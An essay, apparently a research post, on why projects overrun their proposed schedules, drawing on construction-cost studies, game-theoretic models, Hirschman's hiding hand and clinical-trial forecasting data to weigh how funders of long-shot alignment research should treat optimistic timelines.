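An average overrun among finished projects doesn't by itself prove deceit. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has argued with his co-authors that promoters must be misrepresenting their forecasts, because honest errors would average about zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that honest errors do average about zero across all proposed projects, but not across the approved ones. Nobody builds the rejected projects, so nobody finds out that many of their forecasts were too pessimistic.

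Selection doesn't rule out deceit. Eliasson and Fosgerau write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but "cannot refute his conclusion", and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Both can affect the same competition. If every applicant cuts a year from an honest schedule, the funder will pick the same project as before, and its overrun will be a year longer.

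Research funders lack evidence on how long the projects they rejected would have taken. Some of those projects find money elsewhere, and a funder could compare their original schedules with their finishing dates. If they also overran on average, selection by the funder couldn't fully explain the overruns.

### When a funder picks the optimist

Applicants choose among their own ideas before a funder chooses among proposals. Suppose each of the twenty applicants in the earlier example first compares ten agendas, with the same spread of true durations and errors as before, and proposes the one that looks quickest. The average estimate will be 4.7 years, and the average project will take 6.4. If the funder then picks the shortest of the twenty proposals, it is in effect picking the shortest of 200 estimates. That project will have an estimate of about 2.2 years and take about 5.1.

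Without the applicants' own selection, the chosen project was estimated at 4.0 years and took 6.0. Selecting twice finds a project that is nearly a year quicker, but the gap between estimate and result grows from 2.0 years to 2.9. This assumes that all 200 errors are independent. Researchers who read the same papers will make some of the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap.

The funder could also correct for this wrongly. Moving the 2.2-year estimate halfway towards 8 years, the average for all agendas, gives the right answer of 5.1 years. But if the funder moves it halfway towards 4.7 years, the average of the schedules it has received, it will expect the project to take about 3.5 years. The schedules it has received average less than 8 years because the other applicants also picked the agendas that looked quickest to them.

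So far the errors have all been one-off mistakes about particular projects. People also differ in how optimistic they are in general, and Eliasson presumes that optimistic people are more likely to become project managers and to propose ideas. Suppose that in the original example of twenty proposals, without the choice among agendas, each applicant also has a personal leaning towards long or short schedules, with an average of zero and a standard deviation that is also 1.5 years. The shortest proposal will now have a schedule of about 3.1 years and take about 6.4. Half of that overrun comes from the winner's personal leaning, so the winner's schedules are typically about 1.6 years too short for that reason, even though the applicants as a group are not optimistic.

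If applicants as a group underestimate how long projects take, as the planning fallacy suggests, that shared bias adds its full amount to the overrun. In later competitions, an applicant who won because of a one-off error will probably propose a more ordinary schedule, but a habitual optimist will promise an early date again, and may win again if the funder hasn't checked how long the last project took.

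## The case that applicants understate schedules on purpose

Selection can make honest forecasts look dishonest, but some forecasters have admitted to lying. Martin Wachs, a professor of urban planning, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US public transport projects. In case after case, they told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost figures and raised its passenger figures to please a local politician. Wachs argued in *When Planners Lie With Numbers* (1989) that planners are sometimes most effective when they present advocacy as neutral technical analysis.

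Wachs suspected that such strategic misrepresentation was "nearly universal" where forecasts influence policy, though he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Brinkman (2003) also argued, in *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*, a doctoral thesis that Wachs supervised, that the difficulty of predicting the future cannot by itself explain why travel forecasts are so optimistic.

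British planners gave similar accounts to Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi. One said that planners often know the budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Another compared approval to a test and said "You are in, when you are in." *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) argues that this competition favours bad projects, because those that look best on paper tend to have the most heavily doctored estimates and so run furthest over budget.

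### What Flyvbjerg inferred from 258 projects

A few dozen interviews cannot show how common the practice is. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) looked for evidence of it in a much larger sample of 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, finished between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion. It compared each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Final costs were 28 per cent higher on average, and 86 per cent of the projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads.

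Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued that honest mistakes would not produce this pattern. If forecasters were only working with poor data or imperfect methods, they would overestimate about as often as they underestimated, and their errors would average roughly zero. Their forecasts should also improve as they gained experience and better methods. But the researchers found no trend in underestimation over 70 years, whether they dated projects by the decision to build (which they knew for 111 of them) or by completion (246). The lack of improvement also led them to reject optimism as the main cause, since they thought it implausible that a whole profession would go on deceiving itself for decades. On their account, experience had taught forecasters that underestimating costs was to their advantage.

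They did not claim to have proved this. They wrote that proof would require asking a large number of forecasters about their intentions, as Wachs had done with a few.

Both halves of the inference are open to doubt. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that honest errors need not average zero among approved projects. The claim about learning assumes that experience corrects optimism, but the managers in Huffman and colleagues' study stayed overconfident even though they learned their ranking after every tournament. Planners get much less feedback, because a large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to the start of operations. Failing to find a trend in 111 projects also doesn't rule one out, and forecasters could have become more skilled while the projects became harder.

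This argument also needs an explanation for why governments didn't learn, since the officials who approve projects would have had 70 years to notice that promoters were lying. Flyvbjerg's later work offers a partial answer, which is that these officials are also spending other people's money and have usually left office by the time the bills arrive.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) takes a milder position, treating optimism and deception as complementary. The authors expect the balance to depend on how well people can learn from past decisions and how closely their incentives match those of the people paying. Weather forecasters get quick feedback and have no reason to lie, so their forecasts are fairly accurate. Small business owners have every reason to forecast accurately but learn little from a single start-up, so their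 errors are mostly delusion. Computer games companies release many titles and could predict their release dates well, but they announce dates they will miss to discourage people from buying a competitor's game. The largest errors occur where learning is poor and incentives are bad, as with one-off concert halls and the first chemical plants of a new type. In a sample of 44 such plants, the final cost was more than twice the initial estimate.

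Long-shot alignment research is probably like concert halls, because few projects have finished and applicants compete for money. If so, an overrun provides little evidence about whether optimism or deceit caused it.

The best evidence for deceit in the infrastructure data is the contrast between rail and road. Rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants from a limited national budget, while road builders usually receive a block grant and divide it up themselves. In a study of why traffic forecasts were wrong, people named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause for 25 per cent of rail projects and for no road projects. But rail projects are also rarer, so planners learn less from them, and stronger competition would worsen the optimizer's curse even if everyone were honest. The difference in overruns between rail and road therefore fits all three explanations, and only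 the stated causes are evidence of deceit in particular.

### When a short schedule pays

Whether it pays to understate a schedule depends on a comparison that applicants can make roughly in their heads. Let p be the chance of winning with an honest schedule and s the chance with a shortened one. W is what the grant is worth to the applicant, and K is the cost they expect to bear for finishing late. The honest schedule is worth p × W and the shortened one s × (W − K), so shortening pays if

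K / W < 1 − p / s

Suppose a shorter schedule raises the chance of winning from 10 to 15 per cent. The penalty for being late would have to exceed a third of the grant's value to make honesty the better choice. If the funder penalizes only one overrun in four, because it can't distinguish a bad estimate from a hard problem, the penalty would have to exceed the full value of the grant.

The inequality also implies that an applicant gains nothing from a shorter schedule if reviewers don't compare schedules, because s then equals p. The same is true if the funder knows as much as the applicant about how long the work will take. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list unequal information among the conditions that encourage deception, along with conflicting interests, different attitudes to risk, different time horizons and unclear accountability. Most of these conditions apply to research grants. A programme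 officer may have changed jobs by the time a six-year project is late, and with several partner institutions it may be hard to tell who caused the delay.

Contractors can sometimes profit from bidding too low, because they can recover their losses after winning. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo call this the "winner's blessing". A bidder who expects to renegotiate offers the lowest price, wins, and then overcharges for the changes that experienced bidders know are coming. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government procurement, defines a related practice, "buying in", as offering a price below expected costs in the hope of raising it after the award or recovering the loss on follow-on contracts. It warns contracting officers that buying in may reduce competition or lead to poor performance. The equivalent in research would be promising to finish in four years while expecting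 to ask for an extension or a second grant in the fourth.

### How honesty can lose when everyone knows the game

A funder that knows applicants understate their schedules might multiply every schedule by 1.5. The table shows how long the funder would then expect three teams to take.

| Team | True duration | Stated schedule | What the funder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 years | 6 years | 9 years |
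| Understating | 6 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Honest and quicker | 5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |

The funder is right about the team that understates its schedule but wrong about the two honest teams. If it chooses the project it expects to finish soonest, it will pick a six-year project over a five-year one.

Everyone in this competition may understand how it works. The funder knows that applicants understate their schedules, applicants know that the funder multiplies their estimates to compensate, and honest teams know that their honesty will put them at a disadvantage. Still, no one gains by changing alone. A funder that stopped multiplying would be wrong about most proposals, and an honest team that needs six years can only get the funder to expect six by writing four. Some applicants might reasonably say that "four years" is not a lie if everyone reads it as six. But a newcomer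 who doesn't know the convention, or a researcher who refuses to write a date she doesn't believe, still loses out.

The multiplier also makes understating more rewarding, because cutting a year from the schedule takes a year and a half, rather than a year, off the time the funder expects the project to take. Applicants hold back from writing "two years" because being late would hurt them and reviewers might not believe them.

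### A signalling game

*Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham, 2013) models this problem formally. In a signalling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other must act on it without knowing whether it is true. In this game, a firm sends the message by bidding to build a road for the government. An able firm can build it for a low cost L, while an unable firm that bids L will overrun by C. Each firm bids either low or high, and the government, which values the road at I, accepts or rejects the bid. The government pays for any overrun, so a winning firm gets the same reward R whatever it bid.

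Say the road is worth 10, the low bid is 6 and the overrun is 5. If the government accepts low bids and rejects high ones, both types of firm will bid low, and the government will learn nothing about a firm from its bid. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. The government's expected gain from accepting a low bid is 10 − 6 − 5 × (1 − γ), where γ is the share of firms that are able. This is positive if more than a fifth of firms are able. If half are able, the government gains 1.5 on average and accepts, though half the roads will overrun. If one in ten is able, it would lose 0.5 on average, so it rejects every bid, including those from firms that could have built the road for 6.

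The government doesn't gain by changing which bids it accepts. If it accepts only high bids, every firm will bid high. If it accepts every bid, an unable firm loses nothing by bidding low.

Cantarelli and colleagues also consider a promise to accept a high bid, H, from firms that fully disclose their costs. They find that the promise is credible only if γ is greater than (H − I) / (H − L). With a high bid of 11, that threshold is again a fifth. But the government would lose by paying 11 for a road worth 10, so it would be tempted to break its promise as soon as it received such a bid. Researchers might similarly distrust a funder that invites realistic schedules. If an honest date shows that a method will arrive too late to be useful, the funder has good reason to turn the proposal down.

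Two other measures do change the outcome. One is to make the firm pay a fraction f of its overrun. An unable firm that bids low then earns R − f × C, and if that is negative it will prefer to lose the contract. Low bids then come only from able firms, so the government can trust them. If f × C is less than R, a dishonest low bid is still worthwhile whenever the government rejects high ones. The measure may also lead a firm to save money by cutting quality where the government can't see it, or to bid unrealistically high to protect itself from the risk. A research team that had to pay for lateness could similarly deliver a weaker result on time.

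The other measure is a benchmark of past performance. In the example with one able firm in ten, the government rejected everybody. If firms' records identify both types correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the government accepts low bids only from firms with good records, its average gain per bidder is 0.1 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.14, so contracting is worthwhile again. But firms then have a reason to hide information about their past projects.

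### Effort and flattery in grant competitions

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) presents the best-known formal model of grant competition, which concerns a different problem, the time that researchers spend on proposals. In the model, each researcher has an idea of some scientific value and decides how much work to put into proposing it. A strong proposal takes less work to write if the idea is good, so reviewers can use the proposal to judge the idea. Winners get to do the research and may also gain a private reward, such as a promotion.

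If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, everyone who can win writes an equally strong proposal. They put in so much work that the weakest winner gains nothing by entering. As the funder supports a smaller share of applicants, the effort wasted per award approaches the value of the science. In the limit, when the funder can support only one of very many proposals, science gains nothing from the award. If researchers also want the private rewards of winning, they will work harder still, and the programme can leave science worse off.

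No one in this model makes a false claim. If applicants compete through flattering claims instead, they waste less time, because changing "six years" to "four" takes a few seconds. But applicants with poor ideas can make that change as easily as those with good ones, so the funder can no longer use the schedule to tell them apart and makes worse choices. A penalty for lateness could make schedules somewhat informative again, because a team that really can finish in four years is less likely to be penalized for promising to.

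Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, objects that effort spent on proposals need not be wasted. Among 2,640 US professors, those who planned to spend more time raising funds did not expect to spend significantly less time on research, once he allowed for the funding they expected to win. He suggests that writing a proposal may improve the project. Planning a timetable in detail could do that, for instance by revealing an overlooked step, but shortening the timetable the night before the deadline could not.

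### The ethical argument

Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021) argue in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* that project funding pushes researchers to mislead people, even though codes of conduct forbid it. They take five values from prominent codes (accountability, honesty, impartiality, responsibility and fairness) and argue that competitive grants lead people to violate each one. They distinguish incentives, which make bad conduct more likely, from "forces", which make it a condition of taking part.

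One argument is that most funders require detailed timelines and milestones, but the course of research is notoriously hard to predict, so applicants have to make claims they cannot justify. This violates accountability even if they believe what they write. On this account, even an honest researcher who guesses that her project will take six years has a problem, because the form asks her to present that guess as a plan.

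Applicants who go further than the form requires raise problems of honesty and fairness. Conix and his co-authors doubt that a research integrity commission would seriously investigate an ill-justified timeline. They argue that this tolerance is unfair to researchers who refuse to write such timelines. The honest team in the multiplier example loses the grant and has no one to complain to.

Competition can also lead applicants to overstate how long their work will take. Some propose work they have already partly finished, because reviewers seem to prefer projects that are certain to succeed. This head start, rather than good forecasting, will make their schedules look realistic or even cautious.

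Conix and colleagues expect that dropping the requirement for strict timelines would not achieve much, because applicants would keep including milestones to strengthen their case. Their article is an opinion piece, and they concede that researchers have rarely or never studied most of the practices it describes. They rely on readers to recognise these practices, and admit to having engaged in some themselves. The argument about unjustified claims holds even if few applicants lie, since it depends only on what the forms ask for, but the claim that misstatement is widespread needs survey evidence, such as applicants' own admissions.

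### Disputes over the construction data

Several researchers reject the data behind Flyvbjerg's case. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy as a cause of cost overruns is an artefact of the researchers' methods. They are criticising the optimism explanation, but the argument for deceit uses the same overruns. Other critics reject the choice between error and deceit, because large projects go wrong for many reasons at once.

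Much of the dispute is about which estimate to measure overruns from. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate at the decision to build, when the design is often still rough. Critics say this compares two different projects, because the design changes afterward. Los Angeles' Blue Line, for example, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after planners made the first estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the early estimate is the one that matters, because decision makers act on it. They also argued that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs that they know will come later, then add them gradually.

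Eliasson's Swedish projects, whose costs rose mostly before the final go-ahead, show how much depends on the choice of starting point. That choice is less controversial for a research grant, because the funder commits its money on the basis of the proposal. But a change of plan is more often a good sign in research than on a railway. A team that drops its original method after two years because it has found a better one will miss its schedule without having deceived anyone.

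### How research groups differ from construction promoters

Research groups apply for grants every few years, often to the same funders, whereas a city may build one metro in a generation. Long-shot alignment research has few funders, and their staff probably talk to one another, so a reputation for missed dates could seriously hurt a group's chances of future grants, which raises K in the inequality above. But that reputation can form only if somebody compares old schedules with finishing dates, and a funder that never does so gives applicants no more reason to be honest than a one-off contract would.

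Research proposals also face peer reviewers, a check that construction promoters often escape. Reviewers who have tried to prove similar theorems can recognise an absurd timetable. But they write proposals too, and may accept a schedule that is no more optimistic than their own. If the project is unlikely to succeed, they may not know how long the work should take.

Applicants may not know how long their work will take, and this weakens the case for deliberate deceit more than reputation or peer review does. The British planner knew the real cost because other people had built railways before, but someone proposing a new approach to provable safety has no such figure to hide. She may honestly think the work could take anywhere from four to ten years. If she then writes "four", her plan may still be possible. Eurotunnel's estimate was possible too when it told investors in 1987 that 10 per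 cent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs on the Channel Tunnel. Construction costs rose by 80 per cent. The World Bank calls this kind of estimating the "Everything-Goes-According-to-Plan" principle. Whether such an estimate is a lie depends on whether the applicant knows that the funder will read her best case as the outcome she thinks most likely.

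## The case that optimistic schedules do little harm

Some people accept that first estimates are too low but see nothing wrong with that. When a new transport terminal in San Francisco ran about $300 million over budget, former mayor Willie Brown called the first budget for such a project "just a down payment". He argued that voters and officials would reject every big project if they knew its full cost in advance. *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (Flyvbjerg, 2016) quotes him and calls this the oldest and most common justification for low estimates.

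### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, turned this justification into a theory. His main example is a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which got about 85 per cent of its raw material from one variety of bamboo. In the mill's seventh year the bamboo flowered, as it does once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the country and began research on other fast-growing plants, so the mill survived with a more varied supply. Hirschman thought planners who had foreseen this trouble would probably never have built the mill.

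Hirschman argued that people underrate their ability to solve problems, because "creativity always comes as a surprise to us". If they also saw every difficulty ahead, they would turn down projects that they could complete. Underestimating the difficulties by about as much offsets their underestimate of their ability and gets them to start. Hirschman called this the hiding hand.

Underestimating a project's difficulties helps only if people are "caught" by the time trouble appears, meaning they have invested so much money, effort and prestige that they would rather solve the problem than give up. Hirschman compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that ran into similar financial trouble. The administrators soon abandoned a scheme to grow groundnuts. The managers of the Owen Falls hydroelectric station, which was much harder to abandon, found new customers in Kenya and smaller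 Ugandan towns, and the station eventually succeeded.

Similarly, a research team may drop its agenda if its planned proof fails in the third month, but if the proof fails in the third year, the team will look much harder for another route because it has tools, staff and a reputation at stake.

But Hirschman thought the hiding hand was most useful where people have little experience of solving problems, and least needed where invention is routine, as it is in research. The leaders of long-shot projects also seem more likely to overrate their agendas than to underrate them. The argument fits cautious funders better. Suppose a project will take eight years at $1 million a year and its result is worth $10 million, but the funder values it at only $6 million. The funder would reject an honest eight-year proposal because it costs $8 million, and a net gain of $2 million would be lost. But it would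 accept a four-year proposal, and on learning in year four that the team needs four more years, it would continue, because the remaining $4 million is less than $6 million.

The same steps also lead the funder to complete a project that really is worth $6 million, and lose $2 million on it. With these figures, hiding the extra years leaves the funder better off only if it undervalues more than half of the projects it completes this way.

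### What happened when researchers tested it

Flyvbjerg tested the principle on 2,062 infrastructure projects built between 1927 and 2013. He reasoned that if the hiding hand were typical, benefits would exceed their forecasts by more than costs did, and estimates would improve as planners learned. He found that the average project had a substantial cost overrun and benefit shortfall. He also objected that Hirschman had drawn a general principle from only 11 projects, picked by their outcomes. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the more common pattern the "malevolent hiding hand", in which planners underestimate the difficulties and overestimate their ability to deal with them.

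Ika (2018) replied in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* that the test was a straw man because it ignored unintended effects and the costs and benefits over a project's whole life. Lepenies (2018) objected in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding* that a statistical test was the wrong way to judge a qualitative insight. *The Hiding Hand* (2018), another reply, conceded that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but found Flyvbjerg too quick to dismiss it. Flyvbjerg (2018) answered in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that the hiding hand occurs in about a fifth of projects, whereas Hirschman had claimed it was typical.

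Ika's own sample of 161 World Bank projects favoured Hirschman, as did a later sample of 43 dams in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023). Both studies compared projects that went badly during construction but succeeded in the end (the hiding hand) with projects that went badly and then failed (the malevolent hiding hand). Ika found the first in 13 per cent of his projects and the second in 3 per cent. For the dams, the figures were 33 and 21 per cent. The 14 dams that overran their budgets by more than a tenth and still paid off gained a total of $11.3 billion, while the nine that overran and did not pay off lost $2.3 billion.

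Hirschman's argument requires both that a dam paid off despite going over budget and that planners would have rejected it if they had known its true cost. The published figures imply that ten of the 14 dams would have passed a cost-benefit test even at their true cost. For example, planners expected the Ertan dam in China to bring benefits of $3.4 billion, so they would still have built it if they had known that it would cost $2.0 billion instead of $1.8 billion. Only four dams would have failed the test, and those four gained about $1.8 billion, less than the nine bad dams lost. Hirschman might answer that planners don't decide by cost-benefit tests alone, and that a full list of the difficulties would have deterred them from building some of the other ten.

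None of these samples includes research. A research result can be worth far more than anyone forecast, which supports Hirschman's argument. But long shots usually produce nothing, in which case no unexpected benefit makes up for the extra years.

### The research optimist's five defences

*The Research Optimist's Defense*, by Benjamin and Kimmelman, examines a wider set of arguments about clinical research, where investigators tend to overestimate the chance that a trial will confirm its hypothesis or recruit enough patients. It considers five defences of this optimism and concludes that each has some force, but that none removes the moral concern about optimism across a whole research community. Each defence has a counterpart for schedules.

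Agnosticism, the view that nobody can objectively assess whether a researcher was too optimistic, is nearly right about a single project, since a team that gave itself a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time may just have been unlucky. It is much less true of a group. If ten teams each gave themselves a 60 per cent chance and those estimates were accurate, the chance of two or fewer finishing on time would be about 1 per cent, provided their delays were independent.

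One sceptical view is that forecasts are hard to interpret because researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities. "Four years" in a proposal could be a best case, a most likely case or a target. The applicant may therefore not be acting in bad faith, but the funder still has to act on the number and can ask which one the applicant meant.

Contrarians think optimism is good for research. They cite the hiding hand, and they also argue that a team may work harder towards a date it believes in. Neither argument depends on the funder believing the date.

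One argument that optimistic schedules do little harm is that oversight corrects for the optimism first. Clinical trials have ethics committees and review panels that could do this. But *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* recommends that members of these bodies be more sceptical of investigators' forecasts for their own trials, and that they press for supporting evidence when the claims are very confident. That advice would be unnecessary if oversight already corrected for optimism. Alignment funders often have less oversight to rely on, since a small programme may have only one or two people reading each proposal.

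A funder can limit the effects of researchers' optimism by adjusting the researchers' estimates, as with Smith and Winkler's shrinkage, even if they remain just as optimistic. This is a reason to reject fatalism, the claim that nobody can change researchers' optimism or its effects.

Part of the moral concern about overselling clinical trials is that a patient may accept a trial's risks because an investigator exaggerated its promise. That concern doesn't apply to optimistic alignment schedules, which mostly harm other applicants and people who were relying on the proposed method.

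### Plans and promises

Many researchers would say that a schedule in a proposal is not a promise. In a 1980 *Science* article quoted in the Good Science Project's newsletter, Richard Muller objected to reviewers who expect a proposal to identify every problem and outline its solution. He wrote that solving those problems is often the research itself, so a proposal should not have to read like an engineering plan.

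On this view, comparing the first schedule with the final date makes little sense. Suppose a team plans to spend four years proving that a certain kind of AI system will never take a forbidden action. In the second year it finds a counterexample, so it spends the next four years on a weaker theorem that turns out to be more useful. A funder could record a two-year overrun, but the team finished a different project, which nobody could have scheduled at the start. The original timetable served its purpose if it showed that the team had thought about the order of the steps and the budget. The team may not even have chosen the length, since a call that offers four years of funding will attract four-year plans.

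This is a good reason not to punish a team for missing a date, but a weaker reason to think the date harmless, because a forecast can mislead people without being a promise. A funder choosing between projects needs to know when each is likely to produce a usable method, whichever route the team takes. The overall effect of changes of plan is also predictable, even if no particular change is. If these changes were as likely to shorten projects as to lengthen them, early finishes would be about as common as late ones. If they usually add time, researchers can allow for that in their estimates without knowing what will go wrong.

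### When readers already discount

Another defence is that experienced reviewers don't take proposals literally. The Good Science Project quotes a University of Pennsylvania professor's version of a common saying, that a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant should have three aims, "2 you've already done and 1 you're never going to do". Applicants run a round of experiments, propose the ones that worked, and use the new grant to prepare the next application. Other scientists it quotes say that applicants need to have done two-thirds or 90 per cent of the work before they apply. A 1978 NIH report noted the practice.

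If everyone reads proposals this way, no one is misled. The team can meet the timetable for the two aims it has already finished, reviewers ignore the timetable for the third, and the grant in effect rewards the team's record. These remarks are from people who dislike the system, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is, but they come from several countries and decades.

The shared understanding has limits, though. The NIH says it cannot legally pay for research that has already been done, so its panels can't openly assume that the proposed work is finished when they score proposals. Outsiders, such as a new philanthropic funder or a first-time applicant, may take the schedule literally. Applicants proposing long shots also have fewer finished aims to include, so more of their schedule describes work that nobody has started.

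Discounting every schedule by the same factor puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, as the multiplier example showed. It also leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, so it can't correct the errors that arise when applicants exaggerate by different amounts. Suppose one project will take five years and another six, and each team is equally likely to state its true duration, two-thirds of it or half of it. The slower project will have the shorter schedule in three of the nine possible combinations. A funder that multiplies both schedules by the average exaggeration will predict durations better, but it will still choose the slower project a third of the time.

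### Research with a deadline

Hirschman's mill could take years to find new raw materials because people would still want paper afterward. An alignment project that perseveres may produce its method after the AI systems it was meant for have arrived. How much this matters depends on when a funder expects those systems to arrive.

Suppose the AI systems that a method is meant to make safe have the same chance of arriving each year if they haven't arrived already. If the funder's median estimate for their arrival is six years away, the method's chance of being ready in time halves with every six years the work takes. The funder must choose between a long shot that promises to take four years but will take eight, and a modest project that promises to take two years and will. If both were finished in time, the long shot would be worth twice as much, after allowing for its lower chance of success.

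The long shot is then the better choice only if it finishes less than one median period after the modest project. The proposals put that gap at two years, but it is really six. With a median of more than six years, the funder should pick the long shot on either schedule, and the optimism doesn't affect its choice. With a median of less than two years, it will pick the modest project on either schedule. In between, the optimistic schedule leads it to the wrong project. The range moves with the value of the long shot:

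| Value of the long shot compared with the modest project | Medians at which the short schedule misleads the funder |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 to 10.3 years |
| 2 times | 2 to 6 years |
| 4 times | 1 to 3 years |
| 10 times | 0.6 to 1.8 years |

The lenient view therefore holds for a funder who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 for AGI, which is far later than every range in the table. It is hard to defend for a funder who expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, as Hassabis does, unless the long shot is worth so much more than the alternative that a delay of a few years can't change the choice. The applicant usually also estimates that value, and may be as optimistic about it as about the date.

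If the median time until the AI systems arrive is four years and the long shot is worth twice as much, a funder that chooses wrongly loses 29 per cent of the value it could have had. Finding out in year four doesn't help much. If the systems haven't arrived by then, the long shot needs four more years and has a 50 per cent chance of being in time, so it is still a better bet than starting the modest project. The funder is then right to continue with a project it should not have chosen. Hirschman conceded that the original investment in Owen Falls might deserve a poor mark, even though later managers were right to ignore the money already spent.

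Urgency can also be an argument for leniency. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins defend the hiding hand partly because poor countries need electricity quickly, and waiting for a perfect appraisal also does harm. A funder in a hurry might prefer to make grants now and accept some bad schedules. But questioning a schedule takes much less time than surveying a dam site. With a median of four years, a month's delay reduces a project's value by about 1.4 per cent, so a month of scrutiny would be worthwhile if it prevented a 29 per cent loss in more than about one grant in twenty.

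## How far research falls behind its proposed schedule

Clinical trials offer the most direct evidence of how often research runs late, because investigators enter a planned completion date in a public registry before they start. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors asked investigators how likely they were to meet that date. On average, the investigators put the chance at 72 per cent, but only 13 per cent of the 536 trials finished on time.

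### What the investigators expected

Between September 2013 and April 2017, the researchers searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, every month for trials that had not yet started recruiting patients. They emailed each trial's principal investigator (the scientist in charge) a survey that took about five minutes, and 740 replied. Each gave forecasts for one trial, within about six months of registering it.

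The researchers asked for three probabilities: that the trial would finish collecting data on its main outcome by the date in its first registry entry, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that its main result would be statistically significant in favour of the new treatment. In 2019 they looked up what had happened. Many trials had not got far enough for all three questions to be answered, so the sample differs from row to row.

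| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by the registered date | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |
| Recruited the planned number | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Significant main result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The investigators' forecasts of completion dates scored about twice that.

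Most of the 0.52 comes from optimism. The average forecast was 72 per cent, which was 59 points too high and adds 0.59², or about 0.35, to the score. A forecaster who gave every trial the true rate of 13 per cent would still have scored 0.12, because the rate alone isn't enough to tell which trials would be punctual. The remaining 0.05 or 0.06 comes from differences between the investigators' forecasts. Those differences would have improved the score if the more confident investigators had run the more punctual trials, but they made it worse. If all the investigators had said 72 per cent, they would have scored 0.46.

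Investigators had almost no idea whether their own trial would finish on time. If one trial that finished on time and one that didn't were picked at random, there was a 55 per cent chance that the investigator of the punctual trial had given the higher forecast, and the margin of error includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The same measure was 64 per cent for recruitment and 76 per cent for the main result, so investigators did have some idea of whether their treatment would work. A third of them gave themselves at least a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time. Among trials whose investigators thought an on-time finish more likely than not, 14 per cent finished on time, hardly more than among all the trials.

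In Buehler and colleagues' experiment, thesis students who predicted a longer time did tend to take longer. This is compatible with the result for trials, since a trial with a five-year plan probably takes longer than one with a two-year plan. The registered dates may therefore put trials in roughly the right order even though investigators can't tell which dates they will miss.

### Who answered and which trials counted

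Only 16.7 per cent of the 4,443 investigators replied. Benjamin and his co-authors compared the respondents with a random sample of 100 non-respondents and found similar citation records and mostly similar trials, although cancer trials made up 32 per cent of the completion-date sample and 43 per cent of the non-respondents' trials. Optimists may have been more likely to reply, which would inflate the 72 per cent. The investigators also weren't rewarded for accuracy, and nearly all of them answered in multiples of five, which may mean they rushed. They had no grant at stake, so most probably meant what they wrote, though some may have wanted to sound confident.

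The 13 per cent is a measured figure, but it looks low beside another in the same paper. Among 7,327 trials that entered the registry in the same years, 27 per cent finished on time. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two calculations treat unfinished trials differently. The 7,327 include only trials with an actual completion date in the registry by December 2019, which leaves out overdue trials that were still running. In the survey sample, the researchers counted a trial as late if it was still open after its planned date.

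This may account for nearly all of the gap. Only 281 of the surveyed trials had closed to recruitment or stopped by the time of the analysis, and 72 trials had finished on time. If all 72 were among the 281, about 26 per cent of the closed trials finished on time, almost the same share as in the registry. The match also suggests that the investigators who replied weren't running unusually late trials. The 13 per cent figure is better for a funder estimating the chance that a project will meet its date, because it also counts overdue projects that are still running.

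Even 13 per cent could be slightly too high. The researchers counted a trial as on time if it closed on or before its registered date, so a trial that ran out of patients and shut early would apparently qualify. The study also measures how often trials overrun but not by how much. A trial that finished a week late counts the same as one that finished three years late, though a funder would care far more about the longer delay.

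### Trials that run out of time or patients

British public funders have unusually complete records. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) expects its trial teams to publish a full report even if they stop early, and 98 per cent of the projects that its Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme funded between 2002 and 2011 published one. The record therefore includes failures.

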